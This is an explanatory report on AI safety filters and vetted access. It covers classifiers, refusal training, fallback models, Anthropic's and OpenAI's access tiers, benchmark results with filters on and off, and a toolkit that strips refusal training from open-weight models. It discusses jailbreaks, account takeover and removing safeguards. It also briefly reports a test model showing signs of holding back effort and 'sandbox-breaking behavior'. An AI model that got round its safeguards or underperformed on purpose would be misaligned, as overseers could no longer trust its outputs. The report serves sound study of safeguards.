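# AI models with and without safety filters: what changes, how easily filters are undone, and whether vetted access protects

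## What safety filters are and what it means to use a model without them

A safety filter is the part of an AI product that stops it from giving certain answers. Companies that run general-purpose AI models build filters in two ways. They train the model to decline certain requests (refusal training), and they add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Other safeguards include checks on account holders and monitoring of past use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest American AI developers, now each offer different customers versions of the same model with different filters.

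The clearest example is a pair of models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that came with the release, describes the two as configurations of one model with the same weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and determine how a model behaves.

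Because Fable and Mythos have identical weights, both carry whatever refusal training the model received. They differ in the classifiers around the model and the rules on who may use which version. Anthropic said in its launch post that in more than 95% of Fable sessions no classifier sent a request elsewhere, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

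### The layers a request meets

The first check is on the account. Before a user types a request, the developer decides which version of a model that account can reach, which can keep a less filtered model away from people the developer has not approved. Only the developer can waive this check. Its strength depends on how much the developer knows about its users, which may be little. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

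The next layer is the input classifier. For cybersecurity, the system card describes two stages. A probe screens all traffic by looking at the main model's internal activations, the signals inside the model as it processes text, so the main model has already begun to process the request when this first check runs. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second language model trained for the purpose, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Because the check covers a whole conversation, it may not flag anything until many turns in. On a benchmark that asks a model to build exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The developer can exempt an account from this layer. Ordinary customers can't remove it themselves, although some can choose what happens after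 a block.

If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still refuse it because of its refusal training, which can cover requests that the classifiers don't. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running harmful influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused the tasks, so the company had to use a version without refusal training to measure the model's capabilities. No account setting removes refusal training, because it is part of the model's weights. Only the developer or someone else with a copy of the weights can remove it, by altering the model. Refusal training seems to do much less against requests that resemble ordinary professional work. With the classifiers off, for instance, Mythos 5 built working exploits when Anthropic gave it benchmark tasks.

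Classifiers also check what the model writes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes systems that act on both harmful requests and harmful outputs during the exchange. Checking the output can catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question. The developer controls output classifiers in the same way as input classifiers.

Monitoring happens after the model has answered, so it cannot block the answer, but it can reveal an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests or a new way of getting past the classifiers. Monitoring needs records, so Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class.

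Some businesses have a degree of control over this last layer through zero data retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no copy of their prompts and answers. Anthropic plans to reconcile these agreements with the 30-day rule by storing the data in infrastructure the customer controls and running automated monitoring there. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* let eligible customers use that model with zero retention until the system was ready. The product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends the same interim exemption to eligible customers in Anthropic's cybersecurity verification programme who already have such an agreement. For now, some of the customers with the fewest filters can also work without the stored record on which the 30-day rule relies.

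### What happens after a block

A blocked request can still get an answer through fallback, which passes the request to a weaker model. Fable 5 did this in the Claude apps, where the weaker model was at first Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user which model had answered. When programmers connect to Fable through Anthropic's main programming interface, a blocked request by default returns a reason for the block instead of an answer, but they can opt in to fallback. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

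Falling back to a weaker model protects only to the extent that the weaker model can't help with the harmful task. Anthropic's system card recommends Opus 4.8 to security professionals for dual-use work, with access through a verification programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic makes the narrower claim that Fable gives an attacker no more help on cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 already does, which depends on the classifiers firing.

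For a few days Fable 5 also had a filter that users could not see. Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, its classifiers covered distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs) and the building of frontier AI systems. When a request was about building frontier AI systems, the product at first weakened its answer without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this angered developers and researchers. Anthropic soon replaced the hidden weakening with an announced block or fallback. A silent filter is bad for users and also makes testing unreliable, because someone who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the filter weakened the answer.

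### Where the line runs

Much of the difficulty in filtering comes from dual use, where the same capability serves legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every question about isolating toxins would also have blocked that research. But a person with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task in the language of ordinary research.

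To draw a line, a developer also needs the idea of uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. Uplift can therefore change as other tools change, even if the model stays the same. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the company would rate the incident as serious. An attacker who got a model to find it today would gain nothing, because every scanner detects it.

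The same post sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block them all. High-risk dual use covers tasks that security professionals perform every day but that imitate an attack, such as penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to break into its own systems. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence, for instance finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find. Benign use is routine protective work like installing patches.

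Vetted access is meant for high-risk dual-use requests. Whether a penetration test is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request seldom proves either. Anthropic therefore said it would block this category on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people known to be acting in good faith. A better classifier cannot fully solve the problem, because the missing information is about the person making the request.

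The line between the two dual-use categories is easier to draw in principle than in practice, where the developer has to judge whether only its own model could find a given flaw. Anthropic handles this with a safety margin, a set of probably harmless requests that the classifier deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin covers a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

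Anthropic has since changed what its filters block several times, making them stricter in some cases and looser in others. A new classifier at the end of June blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the biology classifier's scope, retrained it, and recorded about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, although virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. With Fable 5.1, it began allowing the model to look for software flaws, but not to build exploits for them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor. These figures all come from Anthropic, and they measure how much less often users run into the filters, not whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as before, but that claim needs separate evidence.

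The margin also matters when judging reports of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its filters. Some jailbreaks only reach into the margin and unlock tasks that were already unlikely to do harm. Others unlock one specific harmful behaviour. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. The Amazon researchers whose finding led to the June suspension had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic placed this in the mildest group, arguing that weaker models could do the same. That reasoning follows from the definition of uplift, though the company was judging its own product.

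### Five ways of having fewer filters

Filters differ from model to model, so "with filters on" can mean different things. Claude Opus 4.6 has no classifiers that block cyber requests. Opus 5 has them, but they are looser than Fable 5's. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected them to intervene roughly 85% less often, and that they let users search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. "Unfiltered" is even vaguer, since people use it for at least five arrangements.

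Among models that stay in the developer's hands, the helpful-only model has its safeguards removed most thoroughly. It is trained to follow instructions but gets no refusal training, so that laboratories can measure what a model can do when it does not decline. The main protection left is control over who can use it. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 for expert trials on biological and chemical weapons, and some of the participants came from outside the company. Testers still saw signs that the snapshot considered refusing, or held back effort, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not change its conclusions. It did not directly compare the snapshot's performance with the finished model's.

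A tester's version with the classifiers off differs from a helpful-only snapshot, although reports often describe both as having "safeguards off". The tester's version, which produced the cyber results for Mythos 5, keeps the finished model's refusal training, and there is still control over who may run the test. A model might therefore score low because it declined a task, not because it was unable to do it. In its biology tests, Anthropic used the helpful-only snapshot for tasks where this was likely to happen.

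For vetted customers, the developer relaxes only particular filters, after checking the organisation's identity and purpose. At launch Anthropic lifted the cyber classifiers on Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, while its planned programme for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. Knowing that a customer uses Mythos 5 is therefore not enough to know which filters are off. The model keeps its refusal training, and the account checks and, by default, the 30-day record still apply. OpenAI similarly listed three levels of access for GPT-5.5: a default level, a level with more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, which it paired with stronger verification and account-level controls.

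Some customers benefit from a less filtered model without being able to prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Users have no way to ask for an exploit, so the interface partly serves as a filter.

Cloud settings are the fourth arrangement. A cloud company that hosts models for other businesses can run its own content filters and let customers loosen them, such as a publisher whose manuscripts contain violence. These settings change only the filters that the cloud company lets the customer control. The model keeps its refusal training because its weights have not changed, and the provider can still close the customer's account. A developer may also impose further conditions. For example, Anthropic's 30-day rule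 applied to Mythos-class models on other companies' platforms as well as its own.

The last case is an altered open-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. When people run it on their own machines, the developer has no account to check and no traffic to monitor, and classifiers operate only if the user installs them. Refusal training is the only safeguard included in the download, and an "uncensored" model is a copy from which somebody has removed it. Such a copy may have none of the original developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

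Because of these differences, a result from one arrangement may not hold for another. A test of a helpful-only model, for example, can show what the model is able to do without showing much about what a vetted customer could get from it with half the classifiers running. Three questions need separate answers. What does a model do only when a given filter is off, and does that help someone who means harm more than the tools they already have? How much skill, time and money does it take to remove or bypass the filter without permission? If doing so is easy and cheap, does it still help to reserve the less filtered version for people the developer has checked?

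## How vetted users obtain fewer restrictions

AI companies gave some people more access than others well before they sold filtered and less filtered versions of the same model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Over the following months it released larger versions in steps and shared unreleased ones with a few research groups. This "staged release" delayed public access to the full model until November, when anyone could download the weights.

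Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described a more lasting form of control in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it only through an interface, so it can limit what they do and change the limits later. Vetted access is structured access in which the limits depend on who the user is.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run large programmes that give vetted users fewer restrictions for cybersecurity work, and newer ones for biology. Most public information about these programmes comes from the companies' own announcements and help pages, which are good evidence of what a company promised but not of what it enforces. A list of entry requirements does not show how often reviewers catch false applications, or how soon the company notices that an approved user has begun to misuse the model.

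### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. TestingCatalog reported that the company treated cyber work as dual use and tied access to the user's identity and trustworthiness. In April, OpenAI added more access levels and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, the model refuses less legitimate security work, such as working out what malware does from its compiled code. Individuals could apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff. OpenAI gave the most permissive level first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

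By May the programme had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains how they differ. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get GPT-5.5 with classifiers that block less, so they can use it to find and rank software flaws, analyse malware and check that a patch works. OpenAI's safeguards still block stealing credentials, hiding inside a system, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems.

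OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It is therefore less restricted at least partly because the model itself behaves differently, whereas Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their classifiers. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. They could use it for authorised penetration testing, red teaming (staging a realistic attack to test an organisation's defences) and checking under controlled conditions whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most other security teams.

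OpenAI published a comparison of how its models respond at different access levels. It first asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw. At the default level, the system either flagged the conversation or declined and offered defensive help, such as a tool to check which software versions are vulnerable. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and tested it on a vulnerable server it had set up. OpenAI then asked the models to run the attack against a live target. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested ways to check systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the attack and reported that it had broken into a test service.

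OpenAI chose these few examples, so they illustrate the policy but don't measure how reliably it works. The live-target request, as OpenAI printed it, included no proof that the user had permission to attack the target. If the model at the most permissive level goes ahead anyway, most of the protection has to come from vetting the customer beforehand, the terms of approved use, and monitoring afterwards.

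The login also has to be secure, because anyone who takes over a vetted account gets its reduced restrictions. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security. OpenAI says this setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys and makes account recovery harder to abuse. An organisation can instead attest that its own single sign-on system resists phishing, but OpenAI's post describes no technical test of that claim.

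### Daybreak and the move to GPT-6

Trusted Access for Cyber later became the access system of a wider programme called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates Daybreak's launch to June 2026 and lists its other parts, including an AI agent for finding and patching flaws and a scheme for security companies that want to build on OpenAI's models.

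On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. The company argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers used AI at scale. Another reason for the change was that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

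Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists the permitted work as finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and validating patches. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Daybreak Red adds vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Red users also get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model. The two tiers are divided in roughly the same way as the two vetted levels of May.

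OpenAI tightened the login rules at the same time, making hardware security keys mandatory for all Daybreak accounts from 1 September. Under the May rules, an individual could use a passkey and an organisation could rely on its own sign-on system. Both tiers also require identity verification, continuous monitoring and a legally binding user agreement, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

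Security companies apply separately, through OpenAI's partner programme. OpenAI says that if it judges a product a good fit, its engineers help the company build it, including its safeguards and controls. Partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can put the models into their own products and services, so their customers may benefit from a model without being individually vetted for it.

GPT-6 Astra made this arrangement harder to sustain. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed the model's release over its hacking abilities only days before expanding Daybreak. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber counted as "high" but not "critical" in cyber capability, so the permissive model that vetted users received was below the top risk level. OpenAI still seems to pair a general model with a cyber one, since Anthropic's benchmark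 table for Mythos 5.2 lists results for both GPT-6 Astra and a "GPT-6 Cyber".

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with more restricted access. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. At that stage the public had no filtered version, so vetting decided who could use the model at all.

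Partners were to use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in code, test compiled programs, secure devices and carry out penetration tests. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the flaws partners had fixed, where it could disclose them.

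In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure measures how much a partner has to protect rather than how well it would guard the model, so each newcomer also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need safeguards that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built. The company released Fable 5 to the public the same month, with dual-use cyber work blocked.

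Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which was free but had only one level of access and, according to Anthropic, covered only the Opus and Sonnet models.

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes. Each tier of the new Cyber Verification Program includes Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet, so an approved applicant no longer needs an invitation to use Mythos. The tier determines which cyber filters apply. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists the current conditions, and by early December it also covered Mythos 5.2.

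Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis, building systems that detect attacks, and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can both apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Individuals must provide a government photo ID and describe their work, and they may have to take a live selfie. When the tier opened, Anthropic expected individual researchers to have a record of reporting flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. The current list of things to prepare doesn't require proof of such a record, but a link to one can speed up the review. Much attack-like work is still blocked on this tier. Help Net Security reported that in Anthropic's own test of multistage cyber operations, filters were triggered at some point in 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and in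 none under Red Team Access.

Red Team Access also allows authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, and writing exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Real-time blocks remain on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

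The evidence Anthropic asks for depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It must also provide public information about its services and a redacted document or client reference from recent work. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, show evidence of the testers' skill and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

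Specialized Access has the fewest cyber blocks. It is for teams authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers by attacking them. Each organisation can have up to 25 users. Applicants must explain what they cannot do under Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and sets no target time for the review.

Glasswing members entered this top tier automatically and need no new approval for the models they already use. But Anthropic advises that most critical infrastructure organisations doing defensive work do not need Specialized Access. Some members may therefore have fewer filters than their work would justify if they applied today.

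Anthropic's terms forbid some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can punish these activities afterwards even if no classifier stops them in time. It also warns that its classifiers may still block work that an approved user's tier allows.

### Who checks the conditions

Anthropic's security requirements get stricter with each tier. Defense Access initially requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and API keys that expire within seven days. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model without a person logging in, so anyone who steals one can use the model too. From 15 December 2026, the tier requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer accepts long-lived keys.

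Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on users. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. According to the help page, applicants for the upper tiers attest that they replace their API keys every seven days, but the page's setup instructions for Anthropic's own developer console require them to turn keys off.

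Anthropic can enforce some of these conditions in software. In the console, a workspace stays inactive until its key settings meet the tier's rules, and an organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. For other conditions, Anthropic relies largely on what the applicant attests. It verifies the organisation, but on most plans the organisation's administrator then adds the users. All users must meet the tier's security requirements, and under Red Team Access and Specialized Access they must also belong to the team named in the application. A careless or dishonest administrator could add someone Anthropic would have refused.

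By default, the programme requires customers to accept data retention and allow human review of what the automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this review, so only customers with a retention exemption can use the programme there. The exemption lets customers use every model in the programme with zero retention, but only for internal use.

Internal use means security work on an organisation's own code, products and systems. Approval does not cover work for clients, so even an approved security firm needs separate permission for each client service. In these services, the firm's own staff run the model and customers see only the finished results. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, avoids the need for vetting by returning scan results. Help Net Security reported that Claude Enterprise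 customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the programme.

The conditions have changed quickly. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days and placed each applicant in the highest tier that the information supported. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gave reasons for rejecting organisations, including the risk that somebody would divert the capabilities or that a government would compel access. Anthropic said it was more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By December, it had set separate review targets for Defense Access and Red Team Access and had begun accepting applications for products that give customers defensive results without letting them direct the model.

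An organisation that is refused access can reapply after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw approved access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Vetted access for biology

The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber filters, and the biology safeguards apply in all three tiers. Anthropic planned the reverse for biologists, changing the biology safeguards and keeping the cyber filters. This separation limits the damage from a bad vetting decision or a stolen account, because someone who gets into a penetration tester's account gains help with exploits but not with biological viruses.

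Access for biologists has come more slowly. In August 2026 the public Fable models still blocked professional queries about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic said at the time that it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. When it released Fable 5.1, it said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Help Net Security reported that by November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

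In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described a special access programme for life-science research, which offers a less restricted version of the model to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. OpenAI said it would consider an applicant's intended use and their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

The table compares the programmes by what each company has said about them.

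| Programme or tier | Who can get in | What it opens | What stays blocked, and main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with trusted access (May 2026) | Vetted individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, malware analysis, patch checks | Credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties stay blocked; phishing-resistant login |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber (May 2026) | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | Authorised red teaming, penetration testing, exploit validation | Stronger verification and account-level controls |
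| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue (August 2026) | Approved defenders | Defensive work with general-purpose models | Identity check, monitoring, binding agreement, hardware keys |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red (August 2026) | Approved users with more advanced work | Vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing | Same account conditions as Blue |
| OpenAI: life-science special access (2025) | Vetted customers, for example in biodefence | Less restricted help with biology | Review of biosafety, security and intended use |
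| Anthropic: Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Invited organisations | Mythos models for securing critical software | Anthropic's security requirements |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Most offensive work stays blocked; two-day review target |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems stay blocked; two-week review target |
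| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems to test them | Fewest cyber blocks; review with the US government, no target time |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Advanced biology with Mythos | Cyber filters stay on under the original plan; 30-day retention by default |

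## Tests of one model with its filters on, reduced and off

The access tiers show what a company intends to allow. To measure what the filters change in practice, a tester has to give one model the same tasks at several filter settings. Any large difference in the results then comes from the filters. Few such comparisons are public, and developers ran most of them on their own products.

### Claude Opus 5.5 at four settings

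Anthropic published the clearest comparison in October 2026, when it opened the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times, for a total of 50 trials per setting. Help Net Security reported the results for the default filters, Defense Access and Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the model's success rate with no safeguards.

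| Setting | Trials the filters blocked | Trials the model completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default filters | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point in the trial | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

The default filters account for the whole drop from about two-thirds to zero. "No safeguards" probably means that Anthropic turned off the classifiers and left the trained model unchanged, since it ran the benchmark that way on the earlier Opus 5. If so, the model's refusal training was active at every setting and did little to stop it from doing these tasks.

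The filters made no difference to the result under Red Team Access. An approved red team gets the model's full capability on this benchmark, so protection against misuse has to come from the vetting, the contract and the monitoring. Some blocks remain on that tier, such as the one on deploying ransomware. The test triggered none of them, so it provides no evidence about whether they work.

The Defense Access result is harder to interpret. The model succeeded in all four trials that the filters did not block. In the other 46, a block at the last stage counts the same as a block at the first, so the totals do not show how far the model got before it was blocked. This matters because a real attacker who is already inside a network has gained something, even if the model then stops helping. The totals also do not show whether the four successes came from one easy challenge or from several.

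Fifty trials are enough to tell the settings apart but not to measure a small risk precisely. If the trials were independent, zero successes in 50 would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%, and four successes would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The actual uncertainty is larger because five attempts at the same challenge tend to turn out alike. The figure of 67.6% can't be a simple count out of 50, so Anthropic must have run a different number of trials without safeguards or averaged the results differently.

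A more serious limitation is that nobody was trying to evade the filters. The default filters stopped every trial at the first prompt, which suggests that the opening instructions made the offensive purpose plain, whereas a criminal would have good reason to hide it. The test also appears to have had no harmless tasks for comparison, and a filter that blocked every request would have scored 50 out of 50 too.

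According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results support a narrower claim, that the settings broadly match what is promised for each tier. Whether the sharing is safe depends on who gets into the tiers, which the benchmark does not measure.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had made a similar comparison in June between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights. Anthropic reported in its launch post that Fable 5's classifiers kept it from making any progress on the company's cyber evaluations. Without those classifiers, Mythos 5 built working exploits. The testers also did not try to get around the safeguards in this comparison.

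An outside partner that Anthropic did not name also sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The result doesn't show whether the classifiers or the refusal training stopped the requests. Single requests are also easier for a filter to catch than a long operation in which each step looks ordinary.

For the cyber evaluations, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests outright, whereas the Claude apps sent blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The test therefore shows that Fable 5 contributed nothing, but not what a user could have got from Opus 4.8.

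The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, quotes the Opus 5 system card's average success rates for four models on nine challenges, apparently from CyScenarioBench and with safeguards off. The rates were 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 3.3% for the smaller Sonnet 5. On these figures, passing a task from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would cut the chance of success roughly in half. Any further protection has to come from Opus 4.8's own filters. Opus 5 would have given more help than Opus 4.8 as the fallback model.

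The filters seem to reduce Fable 5's ability on ordinary work only slightly. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 enabled, four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index. No independent evaluation of Mythos 5 was available at the time, so the claim that the two models perform equally well when no classifier fires rested on Anthropic's word and their shared weights, though shared weights are a strong reason to believe it.

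### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Outsiders can't switch off the classifiers on a model that a company hosts, but they can remove the refusal training from an open-weight model and compare the altered copy with the original. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released software for this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and tried it on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

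Ideally, a tester would put realistic dangerous questions to both versions and have experts check the answers. The authors knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could create a security risk. They measured two simpler quantities instead and multiplied them:

usable dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to dangerous work. The software checks which of the four options has the highest probability in the model's output, so it can record an answer even when the model would have refused to give one.

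The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The authors used one AI model to write 1,111 such requests: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Another AI system then judged whether each response complied or refused.

The safety gap is the capability score without safeguards minus the score with them. For the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions was about 85%. Original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, and altered ones with up to 95%. Combining these approximate figures gives an illustration, not the measured result for that model:

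- with safeguards: 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425
- without safeguards: 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075
- safety gap: 0.8075 − 0.0425 = 0.765

The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly. With the same compliance rates, its score would rise from 0.0275 to 0.5225, a gap of 0.495. In both examples, the altered copy scores 19 times as high as the original. The gap is wider for the large model because its altered copy has more knowledge to disclose.

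Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance, so refusal training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. The gap between the original and modified versions grew with model size in both families. The original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, except for a 70-billion-parameter model that complied more often even with its safeguards in place. Someone who tested only the original versions would have seen almost no sign that the larger models had become more dangerous.

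The formula multiplies accuracy on one set of questions by compliance on another, so it is a good estimate only if the model is as accurate on the harmful requests it answers as on the harmless exam questions. Suppose an altered model answers 95% of harmful requests and gets 85% of the exam questions right, but is right on only 40% of the harmful requests it answers. Its true score would be 0.38, but the formula would give 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger in this way.

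Guessing also distorts the score. A fully compliant model that knew nothing would still get about 25% of four-option questions right, and so score 0.25. Corrected for guessing, 55% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers, and 85% accuracy to about 80%. The raw scores therefore make small models look more dangerous than they are and understate how much knowledge grows with model size.

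Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage to a model's writing. One of the two removal methods made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in the larger models. The other left answer quality about the same. A person who wants written instructions would notice this difference, but the formula does not include it.

The findings also come from only two families of 2024 models, whose main protection was refusal training, so they cannot show how much a hosted model's classifiers add to that protection. The score does not measure uplift, because the authors did not compare the models' answers with what a person could find in a library or through a search engine.

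### Publishing results from before and after safeguards

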